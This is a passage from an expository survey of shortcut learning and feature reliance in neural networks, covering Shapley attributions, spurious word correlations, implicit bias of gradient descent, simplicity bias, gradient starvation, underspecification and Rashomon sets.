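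Suppressors can also get nonzero conditional values. In the sensor example, the model x₁ − x₂ outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1. The interventional values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. If the signal and the disturbance are normally distributed, the conditional values are 0.5 each.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and conditional values suit different purposes. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they give zero to a feature that the model does not use, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they spread credit among correlated features. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features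 that the model does use. They suggest that conditional values could therefore help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers excluded.

They also tested both versions on a loan model. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages. This reduced the predicted risk of default much more when they used the interventional ranking. That result almost follows from how the values are defined, since in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly how much the edit changes the output.

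Conditional values did better in a test that combined real gene measurements from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A lasso model tends to select only some of a group of correlated genes, and ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the true 40. Interventional values worked about as well, and took seconds instead of hours, when the model was fitted with a mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties, which spreads weight among correlated genes.

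In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional version is the right way to drop a feature. The main objection to this version is that it feeds the model inputs that never occur, such as two "copies" with different values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions as answers to different questions, one about what happens if we change a feature and the other about what we can predict after observing it.

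Conditional values can't show which feature a model relies on when the features always agree, because they depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that uses shape and one that uses background have identical conditional values. Interventional values can distinguish them, but only because they use inputs that don't occur in the data, such as a cow on sand.

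### Are single-word correlations spurious?

Language researchers disagree about which correlations a model should be allowed to use. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or used sarcastically. Gardner and colleagues call a task a *competency problem* if every label is equally likely given any single feature, so that only combinations of features are informative. They accept that a system built just to sort reviews may usefully exploit the word, but they are concerned with tests of whether a machine understands language.

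They also model how people introduce such correlations when they write examples. Suppose a writer thinks of equally many "yes" and "no" examples containing some word, but discards the "no" examples with probability r. For every "yes" example that remains, there are 1 − r "no" examples, so the share of "yes" is

1 ÷ (2 − r).

This share is one half if r is zero and two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes small deviations easier to detect. If a word appears with one of three labels 36 per cent of the time instead of 33.3, the deviation is about 0.6 standard errors in 100 examples and 5.7 in 10,000.

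Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of statistically significant correlations between words and labels in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, even for common words such as "for" and "to". To test whether these correlations affected a trained model, they gave it single words with no other text. For each label, the average probability the model assigned was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. For a model trained on a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. These results suggest that the models relied on the correlated words, but the researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that a word may affect the model differently within a sentence.

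Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlation is a poor guide to which words should matter. He imagines reviews such as "the pizza was delicious", where the sentiment depends on the verb ("was" or "wasn't") and the adjective, but not on the food. If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" correlates with positive sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain "wasn't", neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" correlates with the sentiment, although changing either one reverses it. This is an exclusive-or, the only case in which Gardner and colleagues' condition holds for both words.

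Such an exact balance is unlikely in real text. If only a tenth of both positive and negative reviews contain a negation, 90 per cent of the reviews with a favourable adjective are positive, even if the writers introduced no bias. Eisenstein agrees that the correlation with "pizza" is worth removing, but his reason is that the food doesn't affect the sentiment and tastes may differ elsewhere. Recognising this takes knowledge of the task beyond the correlations.

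Joshi and colleagues develop this distinction using two probabilities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing it would change the label of an example that contains it. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both probabilities are low for a director's name in a film review, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. On this view, relying on "not" is a fault only if the model neglects the other words that matter.

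Researchers tested this with two features of sentence pairs. One was an irrelevant "!!" added to some examples. The other was the overlap in words between the two sentences, which often helps determine whether one follows from the other. For example, "the actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor", but "the teacher paid the doctor" does not. When the researchers removed information about overlap from a model's activations, accuracy dropped sharply on examples where overlap suggested the wrong answer. Removing information about "!!" made little difference.

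A necessary feature also complicates conflict tests, because changing the correct answer while keeping the feature means changing something else. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap where the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model got 93.6 per cent right on pairs from the dataset it had trained on, but only 56.2 per cent on HANS, a specially built set. The HANS pairs also require the model to understand grammar that the training data rarely tests, such as the passive voice, so reliance on word overlap may explain only part of its errors on HANS.

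## When several features fit the labels, which one does training pick?

Suppose that two features both determine a label y, which is either 1 or −1, and that they differ only in size:

x₁ = 3y, x₂ = y.

Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, so the labels give no reason to prefer one. *Logistic regression* computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The *margin* of an example is its label times its score, so a right answer has a positive margin. Here every example has the same margin,

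m = 3w₁ + w₂,

and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin grows. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. A small change in w₁ alters the margin three times as much as the same change in w₂, so every step moves w₁ three times as far. If both weights start at zero, w₁ always equals 3w₂, and the features contribute

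w₁x₁ = 9w₂y, w₂x₂ = w₂y

to the score, a ratio of 9 to 1. If a conflict input has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −1, the score is 8w₂, so the model follows x₁. It does the same in the opposite conflict. All of this comes from a difference in scale, which could be as trivial as recording a length in feet instead of yards.

Other algorithms would divide the credit differently. Coordinate descent, which at each step changes only the weight with the largest effect on the loss, would leave x₂ unused. Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, would at first move both weights equally, splitting the credit 3 to 1.

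### The maximum-margin solution

The 9-to-1 split is a case of a general theorem. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when gradient descent minimises the logistic loss on data that some weighted sum of the inputs classifies perfectly, the weights grow without limit but their proportions approach those of the *maximum-margin solution*. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

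In the example, the maximum-margin solution is w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, with a sum of squares of 0.1. Using x₁ alone would need a weight of 1/3, giving a sum of 0.11, while using x₂ alone would need a weight of 1, giving a sum of 1. The sum is smaller with x₁ alone because x₁ is the larger feature and so needs a smaller weight.

The theorem holds for any starting weights, but Soudry and colleagues show that convergence is very slow. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance to the maximum-margin proportions usually shrinks only as 1/log t. The starting weights can therefore matter for a long time. Suppose w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 1. When the two features conflict, the model follows x₂ until the loss has fallen from 0.31 to about 0.10, so stopping training before then produces a model that follows x₂ instead of x₁.

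### Predictivity and availability

Scale is one source of availability, which is how easily a learner extracts and uses a feature. Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets that let them set availability and predictivity separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the chance that its number's sign matches the label, so a larger μ means higher predictivity. The intended feature's predictivity was always 90 per cent, and the shortcut's was 90 per cent or less.

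The researchers then converted the two hidden numbers into an input of 100 numbers, and varied availability in the process. *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a constant, like the 3 in x₁ = 3y. *Nesting* passes the feature through layers of a random network, so the trained network has more to undo before it can use the feature.

To measure what a trained network relied on, they ran it on the grid of 900 agreeing and conflicting inputs described earlier. Their score amounts to

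reliance on the shortcut = 2 × (share of answers that match the shortcut − share that match the intended feature).

A model that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the intended feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The *shortcut bias* is the network's score minus that of the statistically best classifier, which linear discriminant analysis finds for this kind of data.

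When both features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network relied on it more than on the intended feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one set of runs, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 85 per cent and 64 times the amplification of the intended feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. Networks also relied more on a less nested feature than on a more nested one.

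Nonlinearity had a large effect. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, showed little bias. Nonlinear units such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, let a network learn other rules, and a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias.

This is consistent with the 9-to-1 example, where a linear model favoured the larger feature. The features there were exact copies, so the labels did not determine how to divide the weight between them. Hermann and colleagues used data in which each feature adds some information, and they trained with squared error, for which only one linear rule is best. If one feature doubles in size, its weight in that rule halves and the outputs stay the same.

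### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to use because its relation to the label is complicated. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if a decision boundary that uses only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible. One piece is enough when all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but four are needed when the values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes.

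They trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the five-band features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could use the five-band features, since they learned them and reached 100 per cent accuracy when the linear feature was absent from training.

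The same happened with pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the preference lowered ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, always did. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95 per cent on held-out data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help.

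Shah and colleagues analyze a simplified version with one linear feature, one three-band feature and noise. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the linear feature within a few steps, while its weights on the three-band feature barely move from their starting values. A likely reason is that the three-band feature has no average correlation with the label, because one class sits in the middle band and the other on both sides. The first training steps therefore push the weights on that feature up about as often as down.

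An exclusive-or has the same property, since neither of its two parts correlates with the label on its own. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that networks trained with small batches of examples learn a linear shortcut before an exclusive-or. It also proves that, with the amount of data in its analysis, these networks fail to learn the exclusive-or while the shortcut is present.

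### Gradient starvation

These results leave open why a network doesn't learn the other features later. One explanation is that the training signal shrinks. Under cross-entropy, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but 0.0067 at a margin of 5, about 75 times smaller. Once one feature gives most examples a large margin, training on them does little to teach the network other features.

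Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation* and described how frequent features starve rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained model's response to j. They proved this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified, very wide network. Similarly, in the opening example, if x₁ grows from y to 3y, the share of the score that comes from x₂ falls from a half to a tenth.

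In one demonstration, a network was trained to separate two crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When a slight shift left a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training longer, using the Adam optimizer and adding several standard penalties did not change this.

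Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty on the square of the network's score. This keeps margins small, so examples continue to influence training after the network classifies them correctly. They tested it on telling coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training but only 10 per cent in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with the penalty. The penalised network had still learned the colour, since it scored only 9.4 per cent on blank coloured pictures, but when a digit was present it usually relied on the shape.

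The coloured digits are weak evidence of a preference that the labels don't explain. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could match them at most 75 per cent of the time, and colour predicted them better in training. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test data. Their experiment with the CelebA portraits is more relevant because hair colour itself determines the label. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 40.35 to 83.24 per cent, though they used a version of the penalty with four settings to tune.

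### Kernel analyses

A very wide network changes so little in training that mathematicians can treat it as a complicated linear model. Its *neural tangent kernel* describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel splits into patterns of output that the network learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−λt). If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower pattern still has 63 per cent of its error when the faster one's has fallen to 1 per cent of its starting value.

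Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to study two-layer networks. They proved that availability makes no difference to a linear network, but that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. If a shortcut has 85 per cent predictivity and the intended feature has 90 per cent, their μ values are 1.04 and 1.28, so a ReLU network should be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the intended feature's. The proof relies on several approximations and doesn't show how much more sensitive the network is.

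Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, ask what happens when most examples share a shortcut. They model the data as clusters, such as cows on grass or cows on sand, and train a linear network on them. Features that point towards big clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. These features also keep more influence at the end of training. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

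π ÷ (σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the spread within clusters. With σ² = 0.05, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.9 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.5. If there is no spread, both get 1. In this model, imbalance produces a lasting preference only when examples vary within their clusters.

Lim and colleagues then measured availability in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, by computing how closely a way of labelling the pictures matched the kernel's fast patterns. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, mostly matching ones. Labels based on the background, the shortcut in this dataset, had higher availability than the true labels, but the evidence is weak. After 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, the average difference over five runs was 0.015,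 with a reported uncertainty of 0.045. With squared error, the difference was 0.018 and the uncertainty only 0.008.

### When the intended feature is perfect and the shortcut is not

It is harder to explain why a network would use an unreliable shortcut when a perfect feature is available and just as simple. The maximum-margin solution does not always do so. Take the opening example again, but let x₁ have the wrong sign in a few training examples. All examples now need a margin of at least 1, which requires both

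3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding these gives w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The model gives zero weight to the larger feature, however rare the conflicts are. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a similar example to pose the puzzle and identifies two reasons why real classifiers behave differently.

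One reason a model relies on a shortcut even when another feature fits the labels perfectly is that training stops too early. Suppose both features have size 1 and the shortcut agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time. Under a simpler loss, e^(−m), the shortcut's weight levels off at ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, while the perfect feature's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The ratio of the shortcut's weight to the perfect feature's therefore shrinks towards zero, but reducing it from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 245 times as much training. Throughout, the perfect feature outweighs the shortcut when the two conflict at their usual sizes, so the shortcut does harm only if it takes more extreme values than it did in training.

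Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause *statistical skew* and isolated it with an experiment. They made two copies of a set of pictures and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, yet networks trained on the unequal set relied more on the shortcut.

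The other reason, *geometric skew*, affects the maximum-margin solution itself. In real data, some examples are harder than others, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger training sets need larger weights to give every example a margin of 1. A model can save on weights by using the shortcut for the majority and the intended feature mainly for the few conflict examples. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the conflict examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples, in both cases without the shortcut. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is

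at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the shortcut lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. In a test with handwritten digits, the maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on examples with reversed shortcuts as the researchers strengthened the correlation in training.

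Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that noise in the input can have the same effect. Their inputs contain a feature of size 1 that always matches the label, a shortcut of size 10 that matches it 90 per cent of the time, and 298 noise values. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The model correctly classified all the training examples but less than 40 per cent of the test examples. Test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹.

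For the roughly 900 training examples where the shortcut is right, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1, while the perfect feature would need a weight of 1. The model memorises the remaining 100 or so exceptions, which the shortcut gets wrong, by their noise. Small weights that match the noise in these exceptions add up across the 298 noise numbers and raise their margins, while the effects of the same weights on other examples mostly cancel out. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions rare enough and the noise numbers numerous enough, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. New exceptions have different noise, so memorisation doesn't help with them. Accuracy on these was about 30 per cent, against 90 per cent on new examples where the shortcut was right. The face classifiers described earlier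 had a similar pattern.

Neither of the earlier explanations fully covers this case. Puli and colleagues point out that both features are linear, so simplicity can't explain the choice between them, and that the data violate an assumption in the mathematics of gradient starvation. They propose favouring equal margins, because a model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right. They prove that if there are more examples than numbers in each input, a linear model with the same margin on every example must use only the perfect feature. They tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of particular identities.

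| Training loss | Groups known when choosing settings? | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin-limiting (range of four) | yes | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary | no | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin-limiting (range of four) | no | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

These are averages of only two runs, but the improvement appears in every column. In ordinary training on CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights also moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

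Lim and colleagues object that large margins cannot be the only cause. They prove for linear networks that as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one given by squared error. In their clustered data, that boundary still favours the shortcut. This is compatible with the result of Puli and colleagues. In their task, the perfect feature equals the label exactly, so squared error reaches zero only if the model ignores everything else. In the clustered data, inputs vary within each cluster and no weighted sum reproduces the labels exactly, so a linear model has to compromise, and the compromise favours the bigger clusters. Hermann and colleagues also found a shortcut bias in networks trained with squared error, which is further evidence against a pure margin explanation.

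### How much can be predicted in advance?

For a linear model and a known dataset, anyone can compute the maximum-margin solution before training. For artificial features, the researchers set the amplification or the number of bands beforehand, and the networks then relied more on the feature the theory had predicted.

Some predictions also hold for images. Hermann and colleagues suspected that backgrounds are highly available because they fill so much of a photograph. They tested this with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and when the circle covered four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds, networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour. Because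 these experiments changed a suspected cause and observed the effect, they help explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

With unaltered photographs, researchers often have to infer a feature's availability from how the trained model behaves. Hermann and colleagues made the bird predict the label 99 per cent of the time and varied how well the background predicted it. On pictures where the bird and background conflicted, accuracy fell much further than the best classifier's would have, so they concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. Used this way, "availability" means whatever predictivity doesn't explain, so it can't predict what a model will do on the next dataset.

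Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work used partly artificial images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Its own definition depends on how a model performs on conflicting examples, so applying it requires a trained model.

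Lim and colleagues' kernel measure does not need a finished model, but someone has to propose the labelling to test. For Waterbirds, they found theirs by seeing that the only pictures a trained network mostly called "waterbird" were those of waterbirds on water. The measure can also miss a shortcut. When they shrank the birds and trained a network from scratch, its final answers matched the background more closely than the true labels, yet the background had lower availability than the true labels. The network had begun by calling every picture a landbird, the more common class, and this first shortcut hid the background shortcut from the measure. Availability also depends on the network's starting weights. For pictures of cats and dogs in which colour was the shortcut, earlier training on other photographs was enough to make the animal more available than its colour.

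## Do models trained on the same labels rely on the same features?

Two copies of a network can learn from the same labels, reach the same score and still rely on different features. Much of the evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a network further on labelled examples after a long first stage of training called *pretraining*. BERT, a language model from Google, learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, and researchers have fine-tuned it for many tasks.

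### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled like those in SNLI. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same sentence pairs. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT, both set by a random seed. On held-out sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average.

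The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, the test set in which word overlap between the sentences can suggest the wrong answer. In the most revealing group of pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relies only on word overlap gets all of these pairs wrong, and guessing gets half of them right. The copies scored from 5 to 55 per cent. The table divides these pairs by the grammar a model has to notice to answer correctly.

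| Example of a pair where the second sentence does not follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
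| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies agree on the passive sentences in the last row, where nearly every answer matches the overlap. For the other four kinds of sentence, the labels and the pretrained weights together don't determine how a copy will answer.

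McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that are equally good on the training data, so the seed decides which one a copy reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss. The loss can stay low along a path between the weights of two models in the same basin, but it rises between basins.

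Some variation between runs arises because chance differences on individual examples do not average out in a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of fine-tuning BERT to recognise paraphrases. Across runs, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points over the whole distribution. This effect could explain a gap of a point or two between runs, but not a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

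### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The paper distinguishes this from cases where using a shortcut improves held-out performance. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and their suspicion may rest on information that is not in the photograph. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, so we would expect every retrained copy to have the same fault. If retrained copies instead rely on different features, the data did not determine which features the model would use.

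Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the copies depended on fine detail to different degrees. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. Copies of a larger network with far more pretraining were more accurate, but they still varied on low-contrast pictures, where accuracy averaged 46.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary pictures.

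A second experiment changed particular features, so it measured reliance more directly. The researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients, using five seeds for each of three network designs. Held-out scores (a normalised area under the precision-recall curve) were all between 34.59 and 36.61. The records show when staff ordered each blood test, which partly reflects hospital routine. Most patients have blood taken in the morning, but staff also test patients they are worried about at other times. These routines differ between hospitals, so a model that relies on them may fail at another hospital.

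When D'Amour and colleagues moved the records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, the networks' scores fell and differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data, so networks did not need it to predict the labels.

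If one model passes a conflict test, another trained on the same data with the same code may still fail it. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the result of such a test applies only to the individual trained model, and that comparing architectures or training methods requires training each with several seeds.

### The range of reliance among good models

Retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models that fit the data well. Fisher and colleagues define the whole set. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models, a reference model that performs well, and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's. (The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.) *Model class reliance* is then the interval

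[smallest reliance on F in the set, largest reliance on F in the set].

If the smallest reliance value is high, every good model in the class relies on F, whichever algorithm produced it, and if the largest is close to the value for no reliance, none of them relies much on F.

Here is an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is ρ, and the label is y = x₁. Take the class of weighted averages,

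f = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, with w between 0 and 1.

The squared error of f is 2(1 − ρ)(1 − w)², so the best model has w = 1 and no error. Resampling x₁ raises the error by

2w(1 − ρ(1 − w)),

which we can use as the measure of reliance. With ε = 0.01, or 1 per cent of the label's variance, the intervals are:

| Correlation ρ | Weights w in the Rashomon set | Reliance on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1 | 1.86 to 2 |
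| 0.9 | 0.78 to 1 | 1.24 to 2 |
| 0.995 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

In the first row, if we know only the data and that a model in this class has an error below 0.01, we can conclude that it relies heavily on x₁. In the last row, the model could rely on x₁ to any degree, or not at all, because x₂ alone is enough to reach that error. For the same reason, we can't use the accuracy bound to work out how much a model relies on a feature that has a close proxy.

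Whether the interval includes zero reliance matters more than how wide it is. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Using the records of 3,373 defendants in Florida, they examined models that predict the COMPAS score from a few features, and set ε at about 10 per cent of the loss. They measured reliance as a ratio, where 1 means no reliance. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the interval was 1.77 to 3.61, so every good model in the class used this group of features. For race and sex it was 1.00 to 1.56, so a good model could ignore them, and scrambling them would raise no good model's loss by more than 56 per cent. These limits apply to COMPAS itself only if the class contains a good model that relies on the features as much as COMPAS does.

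D'Amour and colleagues deliberately built part of a Rashomon set using genetic data. Genetic variants that tend to occur together can stand in for one another, much like duplicated features in a linear model. They trained 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using different representatives from the same groups of variants. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on other participants. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two sets of participants was only 0.135.

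Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute the interval for neural networks. Retraining with new seeds can show that it is wide but not that it is narrow, because training may never reach some of the good models. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one linear feature and many five-band features. Either kind was enough to predict the labels, but the networks always used the linear one. So when the interval includes zero, we can't infer from the data alone that a model relies on the feature. If we know how the learner behaves, though, we may still be able to predict which features it will use.

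### Changing the starting model

Models trained on the same labels can start from different pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues varied these weights by pretraining a large version of BERT five times on the same text with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the fine-tuned models' ratings had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings.

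To test for reliance on gender, the researchers compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. This correlation measures how closely the differences follow employment statistics, not how large they are. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values. The seed used in pretraining can therefore influence which features a model later relies on, even though the model has not yet seen any of the task's labels.

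*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tries to predict this influence. Probes find rich grammatical information in pretrained models, yet the same models often don't use it after fine-tuning. The paper explains this apparent contradiction with two quantities. One is a feature's *extractability* after pretraining, meaning how easily a probe can learn to read it from the activations. The other is how much evidence in the fine-tuning data favours the feature over its rival, which comes from conflict examples. The more extractable the intended feature, the fewer conflict examples the model needs before it relies on that feature. If the intended feature is as easy to extract as the shortcut, the model may need few or none.

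Researchers can measure extractability before fine-tuning and use it to predict which features a model will prefer, but Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown it causes the preference. A LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, assigns each feature a strength that predicts which of two correlated features a classifier will learn. It finds that strengths for probes correlate only weakly with strengths for fine-tuned models, so probe results may be a poor guide to what a fine-tuned model will learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the work on extractability to training with rewards.

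In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface feature that agreed with it in training. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. The conflict test used sentences with only one of the two features.

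Most of the models could learn each feature when only that feature fitted the labels, even after little pretraining. Two of the four grammatical features were exceptions that needed about 100 million words. When both features fitted the labels, all the models except the public one mostly followed the surface feature. The researchers then replaced up to 1 per cent of the training sentences with conflict examples labelled according to the grammar.

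| Words in pretraining | Share of conflict examples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | around 0%, with mixed results |

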